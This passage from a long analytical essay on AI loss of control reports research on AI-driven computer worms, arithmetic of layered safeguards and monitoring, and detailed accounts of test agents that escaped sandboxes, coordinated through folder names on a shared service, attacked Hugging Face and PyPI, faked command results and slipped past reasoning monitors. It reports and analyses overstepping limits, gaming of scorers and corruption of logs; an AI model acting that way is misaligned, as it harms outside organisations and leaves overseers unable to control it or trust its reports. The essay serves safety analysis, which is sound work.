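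Institutions still decide whether a copy survives, but they are different and more scattered ones. While a model is on its developer's servers, one organisation can turn it off. After it has spread, many computer owners in several countries would each have to find and remove a copy, and a single missed copy could undo the others' work. They have had little preparation. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that very little research addresses what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes the risk as increasingly plausible and still unaddressed.

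### Downloaded models that nobody supervises

A person can download an open model, give it tools and a goal, and leave it running unsupervised, so a model can operate without human control even if it never escapes. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that this risk is at least as severe as loss of control inside AI companies and far harder to reduce. Some researchers are less worried because they expect companies' closed models to stay far enough ahead of open ones to help defend against them.

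*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop one by fixing the flaws it uses. The researchers built a worm around an open-weight model that devised a new attack for each machine. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines with deliberately planted flaws, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run.

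Most of those machines had no chips that could run the model. The worm's software ran on them and sent its queries to machines with suitable chips, so a single copy of the weights could serve many hosts. This weakens the argument that replication is limited to the few servers with such chips, although the worm still needs some of them. In the main experiment, however, the researchers ran the model on their own pool of chips. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in setting up the model on a newly captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. It also had purpose-built tools for installing itself, so people had already solved much of the problem that defeated several models in Palisade's test.

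The researchers did not fine-tune or otherwise alter the model, so whatever refusals its developer had trained into it did not prevent the attacks. The worm did not need a misaligned goal either, because it was doing what its makers intended. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using agents this way than about AI going out of control on its own. That judgment is sound for the near future, when the motive is far more likely to come from a person than from a model. The most practical form of self-replication today is therefore misuse, in which a person directs a model whose weights give it the ability to replicate.

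The worm did not conceal itself, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the study as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. According to the paper, dividing up networks, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing flaws all still block the worm's spread. Each network's owner must apply these defences separately.

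## Whether a highly capable agent could defeat the safeguards around it

The fourth premise is that a capable enough agent could get past both the ordinary network defences that still stop today's self-copying agents and its own developer's safeguards. The premise concerns agents far more capable than any that exist, so its supporters rely mainly on an argument about what superior skill can do. There has been some direct evidence since 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' computers during tests.

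### The argument from superior capability

Whoever designs a safeguard has some opponent in mind. A bank buys a vault door that would delay burglars with good drills for a certain number of hours. Even RAND's highest security level covers attackers only up to the most capable government hackers, because nobody has ever faced a better attacker.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI might become such an opponent. Agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. A safeguard that restricts an agent or might shut it down would hinder almost any goal, so the agent has a reason to remove it even if it isn't hostile to people. Bostrom thought that an agent with enough skill in hacking, manipulating people and planning would be able to do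 so. He also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well while it is weak and misbehaves only once nobody can stop it.

Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, divided the argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and gave each a rough probability, assuming the ones before it. The fifth premise is the one that matters here. It supposes that AI systems have already sought power in ways that did enormous damage, and asks whether this would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost control. Carlsmith put that at 40%. With the other five estimates, the total for the period to 2070 was

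0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. So even a writer who took the danger seriously thought people more likely than not to regain control after a very bad failure, partly because such a failure would alert them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare the contest to a game against a top chess program. Anyone can predict that the program will beat a novice, even though nobody can predict its moves. They argue that listing the ways an AI might escape and blocking each one would not work, because a superior opponent would find a way that was not on the list. They also draw on computer security, where attackers look for strange inputs that a system's designers did not consider or test. They think people would get no second try, because an agent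 that fully succeeded would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

The chess comparison assumes that both players start with the same pieces. A program that has only its king left cannot win, however well it plays, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. An agent behind safeguards also starts with very little, so anyone making the comparison has to explain how it gets more. The usual answer is that the world, unlike a chessboard, has no fixed set of pieces. An agent that can send messages to one person might persuade, trick or pay that person to provide the next thing it needs. That is plausible, but how far the agent could get this way depends on who else is watching and what they can do to stop it.

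### The arithmetic of layered protection

Engineers expect individual safeguards to fail, so they use several. Suppose that an agent has to get out of a sealed test environment, through a network filter, past a program that watches its actions and past a person who reviews the alarms. If each of these four layers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is

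0.1⁴ = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Four mediocre barriers together make a very good one.

The result depends heavily on the failures being independent. Let c be the chance that the agent has one method that defeats all four layers, such as an administrator's password that unlocks the test environment and also switches off the filter and the alarms. The total is then

c + (1 − c) × 0.0001

If c is 5%, this comes to about 5%, roughly 500 times the original figure. Almost all the remaining risk comes from c, so a fifth layer would hardly help unless it also held against that method.

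The argument from superior capability amounts to claiming that c rises with skill, because a better hacker or planner is more likely to find a weakness the layers share. Nobody can measure c reliably in advance. Testers can count how often each layer fails by itself, but those counts don't include shared weaknesses they haven't thought of.

Repeated attempts add to the risk. If one attempt succeeds one time in 10,000, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent attempts is

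1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. Copies of the same model tend to try the same things, so their attempts are not really independent, and the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher if the copies can tell one another what they have learned.

An alarm helps by limiting the number of attempts. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, gets the agent shut down for good with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. However long the agent keeps trying, its chance of ever succeeding is

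s ÷ (s + d)

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding and a one in 100 chance of being detected, an agent has about a 1% chance of succeeding before it is detected. If there is no chance of detection, an agent with unlimited time is certain to succeed. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, similarly argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that detection matters more than prevention, because someone trying to get past a model's refusals has to succeed only once but has to avoid detection every time. Detection works only if people act on the alarm, and a skilled agent might disable it.

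### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people did thousands of years ago, but far more power, because they have better tools and institutions. They conclude that society should focus on how much power AI systems get, and they think it has many ways to limit this. Operators can audit and monitor a system, build in circuit breakers that halt it when it does something unusual, and follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires.

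They also doubt that greater intelligence always brings much greater success. Some tasks involve so much chance that even a perfect reasoner would do only a little better than a good one. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, an agent would lack one of the main possible ways of getting its first allies.

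Their third argument is that an AI system has to earn trust. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

Bostrom's treacherous turn is a direct reply to the argument that good behaviour in small jobs shows how an agent will behave in large ones. The agent may be behaving well only in order to be given the large jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can study and reduce. They may be right, but their argument then depends on developers solving it. An agent might also take power that nobody gave it, for example by stealing a password. A defender of their view can answer that each theft leaves traces, and that an agent starting with little power would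 have to commit many thefts without being noticed. The dispute then depends on how quickly an agent can use its skill to gain access and how quickly people respond.

### Defenders who have AI of their own

Barak concedes more than Narayanan and Kapoor. He supposes that an unaligned superintelligence exists and argues that humanity could still survive it, because the harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. A superintelligence among many others would be in a similar position.

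Barak treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it among attackers, defenders and ordinary business. Suppose that attackers have an amount A, defenders have an amount D, and a unit of computing achieves k times as much in attack as in defence. Barak's condition for keeping the present balance is then roughly

D > kA

Barak claims that k is finite but does not claim to know its value. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately difficult, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. Barak adds that more intelligence would often have helped the victims of famous surprise attacks more than the attackers. Barak also expects aligned systems to discover most of the dangerous technologies first, which would give people time to prepare.

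Barak agrees with the pessimists about one case, in which a single superintelligence has no rivals and sets out to destroy humanity. They disagree about how likely that case is. An AI that speeds up its own improvement might become that powerful before anyone else caught up. In some fields, k may also be very large. In Amodei's comparison of a quickly made virus with a vaccine that takes years, defenders could have much more computing power than attackers and still be too late.

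A more basic difficulty is that D includes only AI that actually works for the defenders. If most advanced models come from similar training methods, a fault in one is probably present in others, and their computing power might move from D to A at the same time. This is the same shared failure discussed in the arithmetic of layers. Barak acknowledges that the outcome depends on having ways to ensure that the other systems pursue the goals people gave them. The argument therefore still relies on alignment, but only to make enough powerful systems safe rather than all of them.

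### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and the other was an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The fullest accounts of what happened are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research.

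The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work separately. But they all installed software from a shared service called Artifactory. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders there, and used a folder's name to ask for help. Other agents found the message and replied in the same way. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the test's scorer worked.

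Artifactory had its own internet connection, and agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to send requests through it. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed. The next day agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secret files, then used another flaw to run commands on those servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production machines and took less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Some of the flaws were zero-days, which the software's makers had not known about.

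This fits two steps in the argument from superior capability well. The agents treated barriers as obstacles to remove, although they were only trying to pass a test, and they found weaknesses that the designers had missed. Artifactory was a weakness common to the separate barriers, which is the risk shown by the arithmetic. It gave the agents a place to meet, a way onto the internet and eventually administrator credentials. OpenAI has since concluded that security needs several overlapping and independent controls, and that designers should assume models may attack the controls themselves.

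The agents did this with known kinds of attack, but many of them worked at once and shared what they found. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a round-up of reactions on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a dispute over whether to call such capabilities "magic". The blogger dislikes the word, recalling that sceptics once said AI would improve only if somebody could "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies then got by ordinary means.

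The agents were also badly mistaken about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But a paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags, without attacking Hugging Face.

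OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents communicating through Artifactory, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Heavy traffic from the agents crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. In the earlier formula, d stayed close to zero because people did not act on the alarms. OpenAI had also not applied its monitors of models' written reasoning to these tests. It later found that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

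Agents also tried to corrupt the record of their actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had faked the result of a command, apparently as a small test. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR.

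The attack first slowed at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons nobody has fully explained. Many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but does not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, and one of them guessed that the server was overloaded and decided to wait.

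Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. This set off an alert, and OpenAI stopped the tests. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face breach when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

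OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights, so the most basic safeguard worked in the end. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable ability soon, and no developer could shut those down or lock away their weights.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, and later found a fourth that its first search had missed. In all four, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes clear that the internet access in the UK AI Security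 Institute's test was deliberate.

Each of Anthropic's models worked alone, and nothing blocked its access to the internet. In the first three incidents Anthropic described, the models got into companies' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether a model can defeat strong safeguards, but good evidence about how models behave after a safeguard has failed.

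Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real but did not stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the company was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run, the model usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

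The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site most Python programmers install software from. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for a phone number, and then for money to pay for one. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all probably run by security companies that check new software. One leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package within about an hour. The model was preparing another when its session ran out of time.

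Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because its own instructions had misled the models. It changed its mind after further experiments. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Misleading instructions cannot explain all of that difference, because the model could see what the evidence meant when it was not working on the task.

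Reminders helped, but their effect faded quickly. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to stay within the systems its task named. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier. Such an instruction is therefore a weak safeguard for a run that lasts many hours.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen did well. However, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it wrongly concluded from that reasoning that the target was simulated. The same bad argument misled both the model and the monitor, so the two were not independent layers of protection in this case.

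In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos describes the OpenAI case as more about containment than about a new kind of attacker, and sees the same lesson in Anthropic's incidents. In McKerchar's view, established security practice still determines what happens. This is largely right about the immediate causes, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But Anthropic also thinks a model should behave well when other protections fail, and its models did not do so in these incidents.

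### Separating the causes

| Incident | Models' tendencies | Test set-up | Interaction among agents | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Persistence, cheating and probing of forbidden systems | Impossible tasks, a shared service and missing monitors | Central | Many runs ended for unknown reasons; Hugging Face revoked access; OpenAI later stopped the tests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Continued after recognising a real target | Open internet connection and a shared company name | None | The model pursued only the exercise |
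| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Attacked when it could not abandon the task | Open internet connection | None | The model pursued only the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Explained away evidence and acted recklessly | Open internet connection | None | PyPI removed the package; the session timed out |
| Anthropic's research model | Misread evidence at first | Open internet connection | None | The model stopped by itself |

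OpenAI's training contributed to the tendencies in its research model. Researchers reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also become more common. These tendencies were in the weights before the July tests began.

The tests then gave them plenty of opportunity. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In later experiments, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. This is a very large effect for a change that leaves the weights alone. But instructions can have such an effect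 only on a model that tends to follow them, so the effect depends partly on the weights.

The message board had effects that neither the weights nor the test set-up would have produced alone. METR thinks the agents together achieved things that even a single long-running agent probably could not have. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. The agents also weakened one another's restraint, much as Vaid's agents copied teammates who cheated. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. METR counted 533 agents as active on the board at the time, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. A few refused, and one agent vetoed another's plan to email a researcher for access. Very few considered alerting a person, and METR found none that tried.

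Some of the danger remained in files that agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model found a stolen signing key in Artifactory, along with code for using it, and made themselves administrators. Their weights had not changed, but they now had access to a tool that earlier agents had built.

### How the objections fare

OpenAI's agents began with very little power and used skill to get more, without anyone choosing to give it to them. This is a problem for any view on which people decide how much power an AI has. But the agents soon lost that power, because Hugging Face and OpenAI revoked credentials, rebuilt servers and ended runs, and the agents could not counter this. Narayanan and Kapoor could also point out that stricter use of least privilege would have removed the login that many of OpenAI's tests shared. The incident gives less support to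 their argument about earning trust. They expect dangerous behaviour to show up where little is at stake, as is meant to be the case in a test before release. The behaviour did show up in a test, but it harmed another company first.

Hugging Face is a good example of Barak's defender with AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system using language models detected the intrusion, and the company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But when it first sent the attack data to leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. In Barak's terms, the commercial safeguards had reduced D without reducing A, since OpenAI's agents were running with many of their own safeguards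 off. This supports the argument that defenders need open models, at least until commercial services can recognise legitimate defenders.

Hugging Face expelled the agents, but only after their main coordinators had stopped for some other reason, so nobody knows whether it would have succeeded if the coordinators had continued. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, evidently thought defences needed to be stronger. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences.

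Both companies' models were trying to finish tests, not to escape or gain lasting control as the agent that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares describe would. OpenAI's agents often thought about evading automatic checks but rarely about hiding from people, and Anthropic found no attempts at concealment. An agent that planned to keep its freedom would presumably have been harder to detect and remove. The incidents show that models can defeat some real safeguards while pursuing an ordinary task, but they leave open whether a much more capable agent could defeat every safeguard people might build.

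METR's investigators also had to consider whether defenders can trust their own AI. Three researchers had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies from these agents, but the agents often adopted the viewpoint of the attackers whose transcripts they were reading, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled the researchers.

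## Why model-level alignment might be necessary and why it is not sufficient

If a capable enough agent could defeat any safeguard, people would want an agent that did not try to. That alone does not make alignment necessary, because a catastrophe also requires other conditions that people may be able to prevent. The fifth premise of the case for weights is that nobody can count on preventing those conditions in the situations that matter.

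### The conditions for a catastrophe

An AI model can bring about a catastrophe, by acting or by advising someone, only if four conditions hold together.

1. The model has a dangerous capability.
2. The model, or a person using it, has a harmful aim.
3. Whoever has the aim can get the means to act on it, such as computing power, money or laboratory materials. A person also needs access to the model.
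4. The defences that should stop the attack fail.

With C, A, M and F standing for the capability, the aim, the means and the failed defences, the chance of catastrophe is

P = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(M | C, A) × P(F | C, A, M)

Eliminating any one of these factors prevents the catastrophe. Model-level alignment acts on the aim, so it is strictly necessary only where nobody can reliably block the capability, the means or the attack itself.

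Whether alignment is necessary depends on how much risk society will accept and how well other measures stop a model with a harmful aim. Suppose that society will accept a risk of 0.1%, and that the other measures would let such a model succeed 5% of the time. Alignment is then necessary, and it has to keep the chance of a harmful aim below one in 50. If the other measures would let the model succeed half the time, that chance has to stay below one in 500. If they would stop it 999 times in 1,000, society could do without alignment. These figures are invented, and they treat the strength of the other measures as fixed, which may overstate it if the model is working to weaken them.

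### Four alternatives to alignment

The most direct alternative is not to train the model. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It lasted two weeks for the newest models, but OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. The company paused again in late September. It also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks and "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

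A company can therefore decline to train or release a model, even under commercial pressure. But OpenAI said it would start a new training run with more alignment work instead of resuming the one that prompted the September pause. The pause gave the company time to improve alignment, but pausing could replace alignment only if every developer able to build such a model abstained for as long as the danger lasted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a joint pause with rival companies in September, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected agreement to be difficult. Abstaining also does not reduce the risk from models that already exist.

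Developers could instead train the model without the dangerous capability. Filtering the training data does this to some extent for biology, but it is poorly suited to agents because the skills that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face were programming, planning and persistence, which customers also pay for. Even in biology, companies have mostly guarded the capability rather than removed it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers could not rule out that their new 2025 models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. The strictest deployment control in Google DeepMind's early safety framework was to prevent access to a capability altogether, which the company called an open research problem.

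Keeping the weights secure stops outsiders from running the model without its safeguards. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on how to use powerful models safely, concedes that such models could be dangerous even if every group developing them were responsible, because governments and terrorists would want access. It therefore calls for information security that also covers knowledge of what the models can do, since other groups are much more likely to build something once they know it is possible.

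But secure weights still run on the developer's own machines, where a misaligned model can do harm or an employee can use an obedient model to do it. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases.

A company that withholds its weights also delays the release of comparable open models by only a few months, the time by which open models trail closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the lag in cyber capabilities is four to seven months. Other developers have reasons to keep publishing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) mentions France's hope of gaining sovereignty in AI, and the French developer Mistral presents its open models as serving that goal. The Journal of Democracy's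 *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues on moral grounds that activists need open models to fight authoritarian governments. A general policy of withholding weights would have to override these interests in several countries at once.

The last alternative is to make society harder to attack. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) argues that it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, because they can switch to open ones, and that governments should therefore focus on the downstream effects. Such defences work no matter which model the attacker uses, but some are slow or inadequate. Even in cybersecurity, where AI also helps defenders, Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time.

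| Measure | Against a hostile user who has the weights | Against a model's own harmful goals |
|---|---|---|
| Not training the model | Works if every developer abstains | Works if every developer abstains |
| Removing the capability | Works until the user restores it | Works only if the model loses general skills too |
| Securing the weights | Keeps the weights from the user | Hinders escape, but not harm from the developer's servers |
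| Strengthening society's defences | Works where defenders are fast enough | Works unless the agent outmatches the defenders |
| Aligning the model | Fails if the user retrains the model | Removes the harmful aim |

None of the four alternatives is reliable today against a model that has harmful goals and is much more skilled than those defending against it. This suggests that if companies build a model that skilled, they will need to align it.

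### Alignment that a user can remove

Anyone who takes a model's weights leaves its filters and account checks behind, which is the basis for arguing that the protection has to be in the weights. But whoever takes the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning cheaply defeats trained refusals, including those that researchers have hardened against tampering, so a hostile user can remove alignment too.

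Let k be the cost of removing a model's alignment and b a hostile user's budget. Alignment stops that user only if

k > b

On a hosted service, k can be high because users have no access to the weights. For a downloaded model, k may be a few hours' work, and it falls to almost nothing once somebody has posted an altered copy. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum essay replying to Dario Amodei, points out that many developers of open models built in few significant guardrails to begin with. It argues that training a model on a constitution, as Anthropic does, provides little or no protection once the weights are open.

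The number of users makes this worse. If one in a million of gpt-oss-120b's three million monthly downloads went to somebody who wanted to kill large numbers of people, that would be three downloads a month, and good behaviour in the other copies would not prevent harm from those three.

Tests so far suggest that developers do not know how to build a model that resists fine-tuning, so defining alignment to include such resistance would not solve the practical problem. Refusals are still useful because they stop people who are impulsive or unskilled, but they protect least against the organised groups most likely to cause a catastrophe.

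Alignment works much better when nobody wants to remove it. A company that uses an agent to run its servers wants the agent to behave well, and so do most people who download a model. If the weights carry a goal that none of these users intended, every copy endangers its own user, even a well-meaning one. Aligning the model protects all these users at once. An aligned model also has no goal of its own that would lead it to copy itself off its developer's servers. If it ended up elsewhere by accident, its good tendencies would remain until somebody trained them away.

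The argument supports removing the capability or withholding the weights to prevent misuse, because a hostile owner cannot easily undo those measures. It supports alignment most strongly when the danger comes from the model's own goals.

The two dangers can also combine. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, training a model on one narrow kind of harmful example made it broadly misaligned. Somebody who retrained a model to help with a single crime might therefore produce an agent that was dangerous to everyone, including its owner. The original developer's alignment work could not prevent this, since the misalignment would come from later training. Preventing it would require keeping the weights or the capability from that person.

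### Harm from models that do what people intend

Suppose alignment succeeds and nobody removes it, so every model does what its developers and users intend. People could still use these models to cause a catastrophe deliberately, or gradually bring one about without meaning to.

The simplest way an aligned model can still contribute to harm is by following a harmful person's orders. Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has integrated AI into its combat and day-to-day operations. Much of an armed group's daily work, such as translating messages or planning journeys, looks like anyone else's, so a model can help without detecting the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about phishing emails.

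Developers could train models to refuse more often, even when the orders come from the developers' own staff. But a model that overrules the people in charge whenever it thinks they are wrong is hard to correct when its own judgment is wrong. A model that always obeys gives its developer, or anyone who takes over the developer, a workforce that will never resign or report a crime. Stephen Casper of Harvard, who studies safeguards for open models, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Shapira, who wants to pause AI development, objected to accusing alignment teams of doing harm on top of doing too little. Casper's position is serious because an aligned superintelligence would still be only as safe as its creators. But if people build such a system anyway, it will still need to be aligned.

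Competition between developers is another way. The Center for AI Safety lists races between companies and countries as a source of catastrophic risk separate from "rogue AIs". Suppose that a company gains g by releasing a model before it has finished testing, and that doing so adds a probability p of a catastrophe costing L. If the company would bear only a fraction s of that cost, it profits from the early release whenever

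g > s × p × L

although the release is worth its risk to everyone together only if g > p × L. Better alignment lowers p but leaves s as it was. Safety measures also cost money, which a hurried rival can save. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. A competitor that skipped this could spend the difference on training.

Agents that each serve their own user well can also produce a result that no user wanted. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two booksellers on Amazon offering a textbook on flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other's set its price at about 1.2706 times the first, presumably because that seller did not have the book and would have to buy it. Each round of changes multiplied the prices by

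0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

which is more than a tenfold rise in ten rounds, and the dearer copy reached $23.7 million before somebody noticed. Both programs worked as their owners had designed them. Nobody was hurt, since nobody had to buy the book, but agents that run power grids or advise rival armies could react to one another in the same way, with much less time for a person to step in.

### Gradual loss of human influence

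*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the slowest of these dangers. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can withhold their cooperation. Ideas spread only if people repeat them. Votes and consumer choices matter too, partly because of this dependence.

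People could lose influence over governments and companies even if no AI model seeks power or disobeys. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies depend less on people. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content, much as some oil states can neglect theirs. Losing influence in one area also makes people more likely to lose it in others. Companies that need few workers can use their profits to shape laws, and a government that needs few people can resist demands to change those laws. People and companies that refuse to hand decisions over to AI lose out to those that agree.

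Making each model loyal to its user would not stop this, and might speed it up, because people delegate more to systems they trust. A model aligned instead with humanity as a whole would sometimes have to act against its user's wishes, and people disagree about what humanity wants.

The argument has weak points. People would still own the companies and have votes, and they could use both to tax and redistribute AI profits. Loyal AI advisers might warn them early. Because the process is slow, they would also have more chances to reverse it than after a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that ownership and votes are only as strong as the institutions that enforce them, and those institutions would be ceasing to depend on people. No experiment can settle this yet. The argument relies on history and reasoning about incentives, so it is less well supported than the claim that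 models can carry misaligned tendencies. It is still enough to show that aligned models do not guarantee a good outcome.

### Frameworks that join the model to the system

Since neither the model nor its surroundings can ensure safety alone, some safety engineers have tried to connect the analysis of one with the analysis of the other. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish "upstream" safety, the study of a general model's abilities and tendencies, from "downstream" safety, the older practice of asking what could go wrong with a particular machine in a particular place.

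McDermid and colleagues summarise four arguments a developer might give that an advanced model is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent one, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or a credible AI adviser has vouched for it. These correspond closely to the conditions for a catastrophe. As models improve, developers can no longer argue that they are unable to cause a catastrophe, and it gets harder to argue that controls would prevent one. Developers then have to rely more on trustworthiness, which amounts to the case for alignment. McDermid and colleagues are most doubtful about relying on an AI adviser. Two models trained on the same data will probably share weaknesses, so the adviser could be wrong in just the cases where the model is dangerous.

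They also explain why testing a component by itself is hard. One of them advised on a flat motor for electric cars. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel or a single one to the rear axle, so approving the motor out of context meant analysing every arrangement. A general-purpose model has far more uses than a motor. They propose nesting the arguments. Claims about the general model support claims about a version adapted to one purpose, which support claims about the whole system, and those support a wider ethical case for using it. A good result for the model is therefore necessary for the larger argument, but not sufficient.

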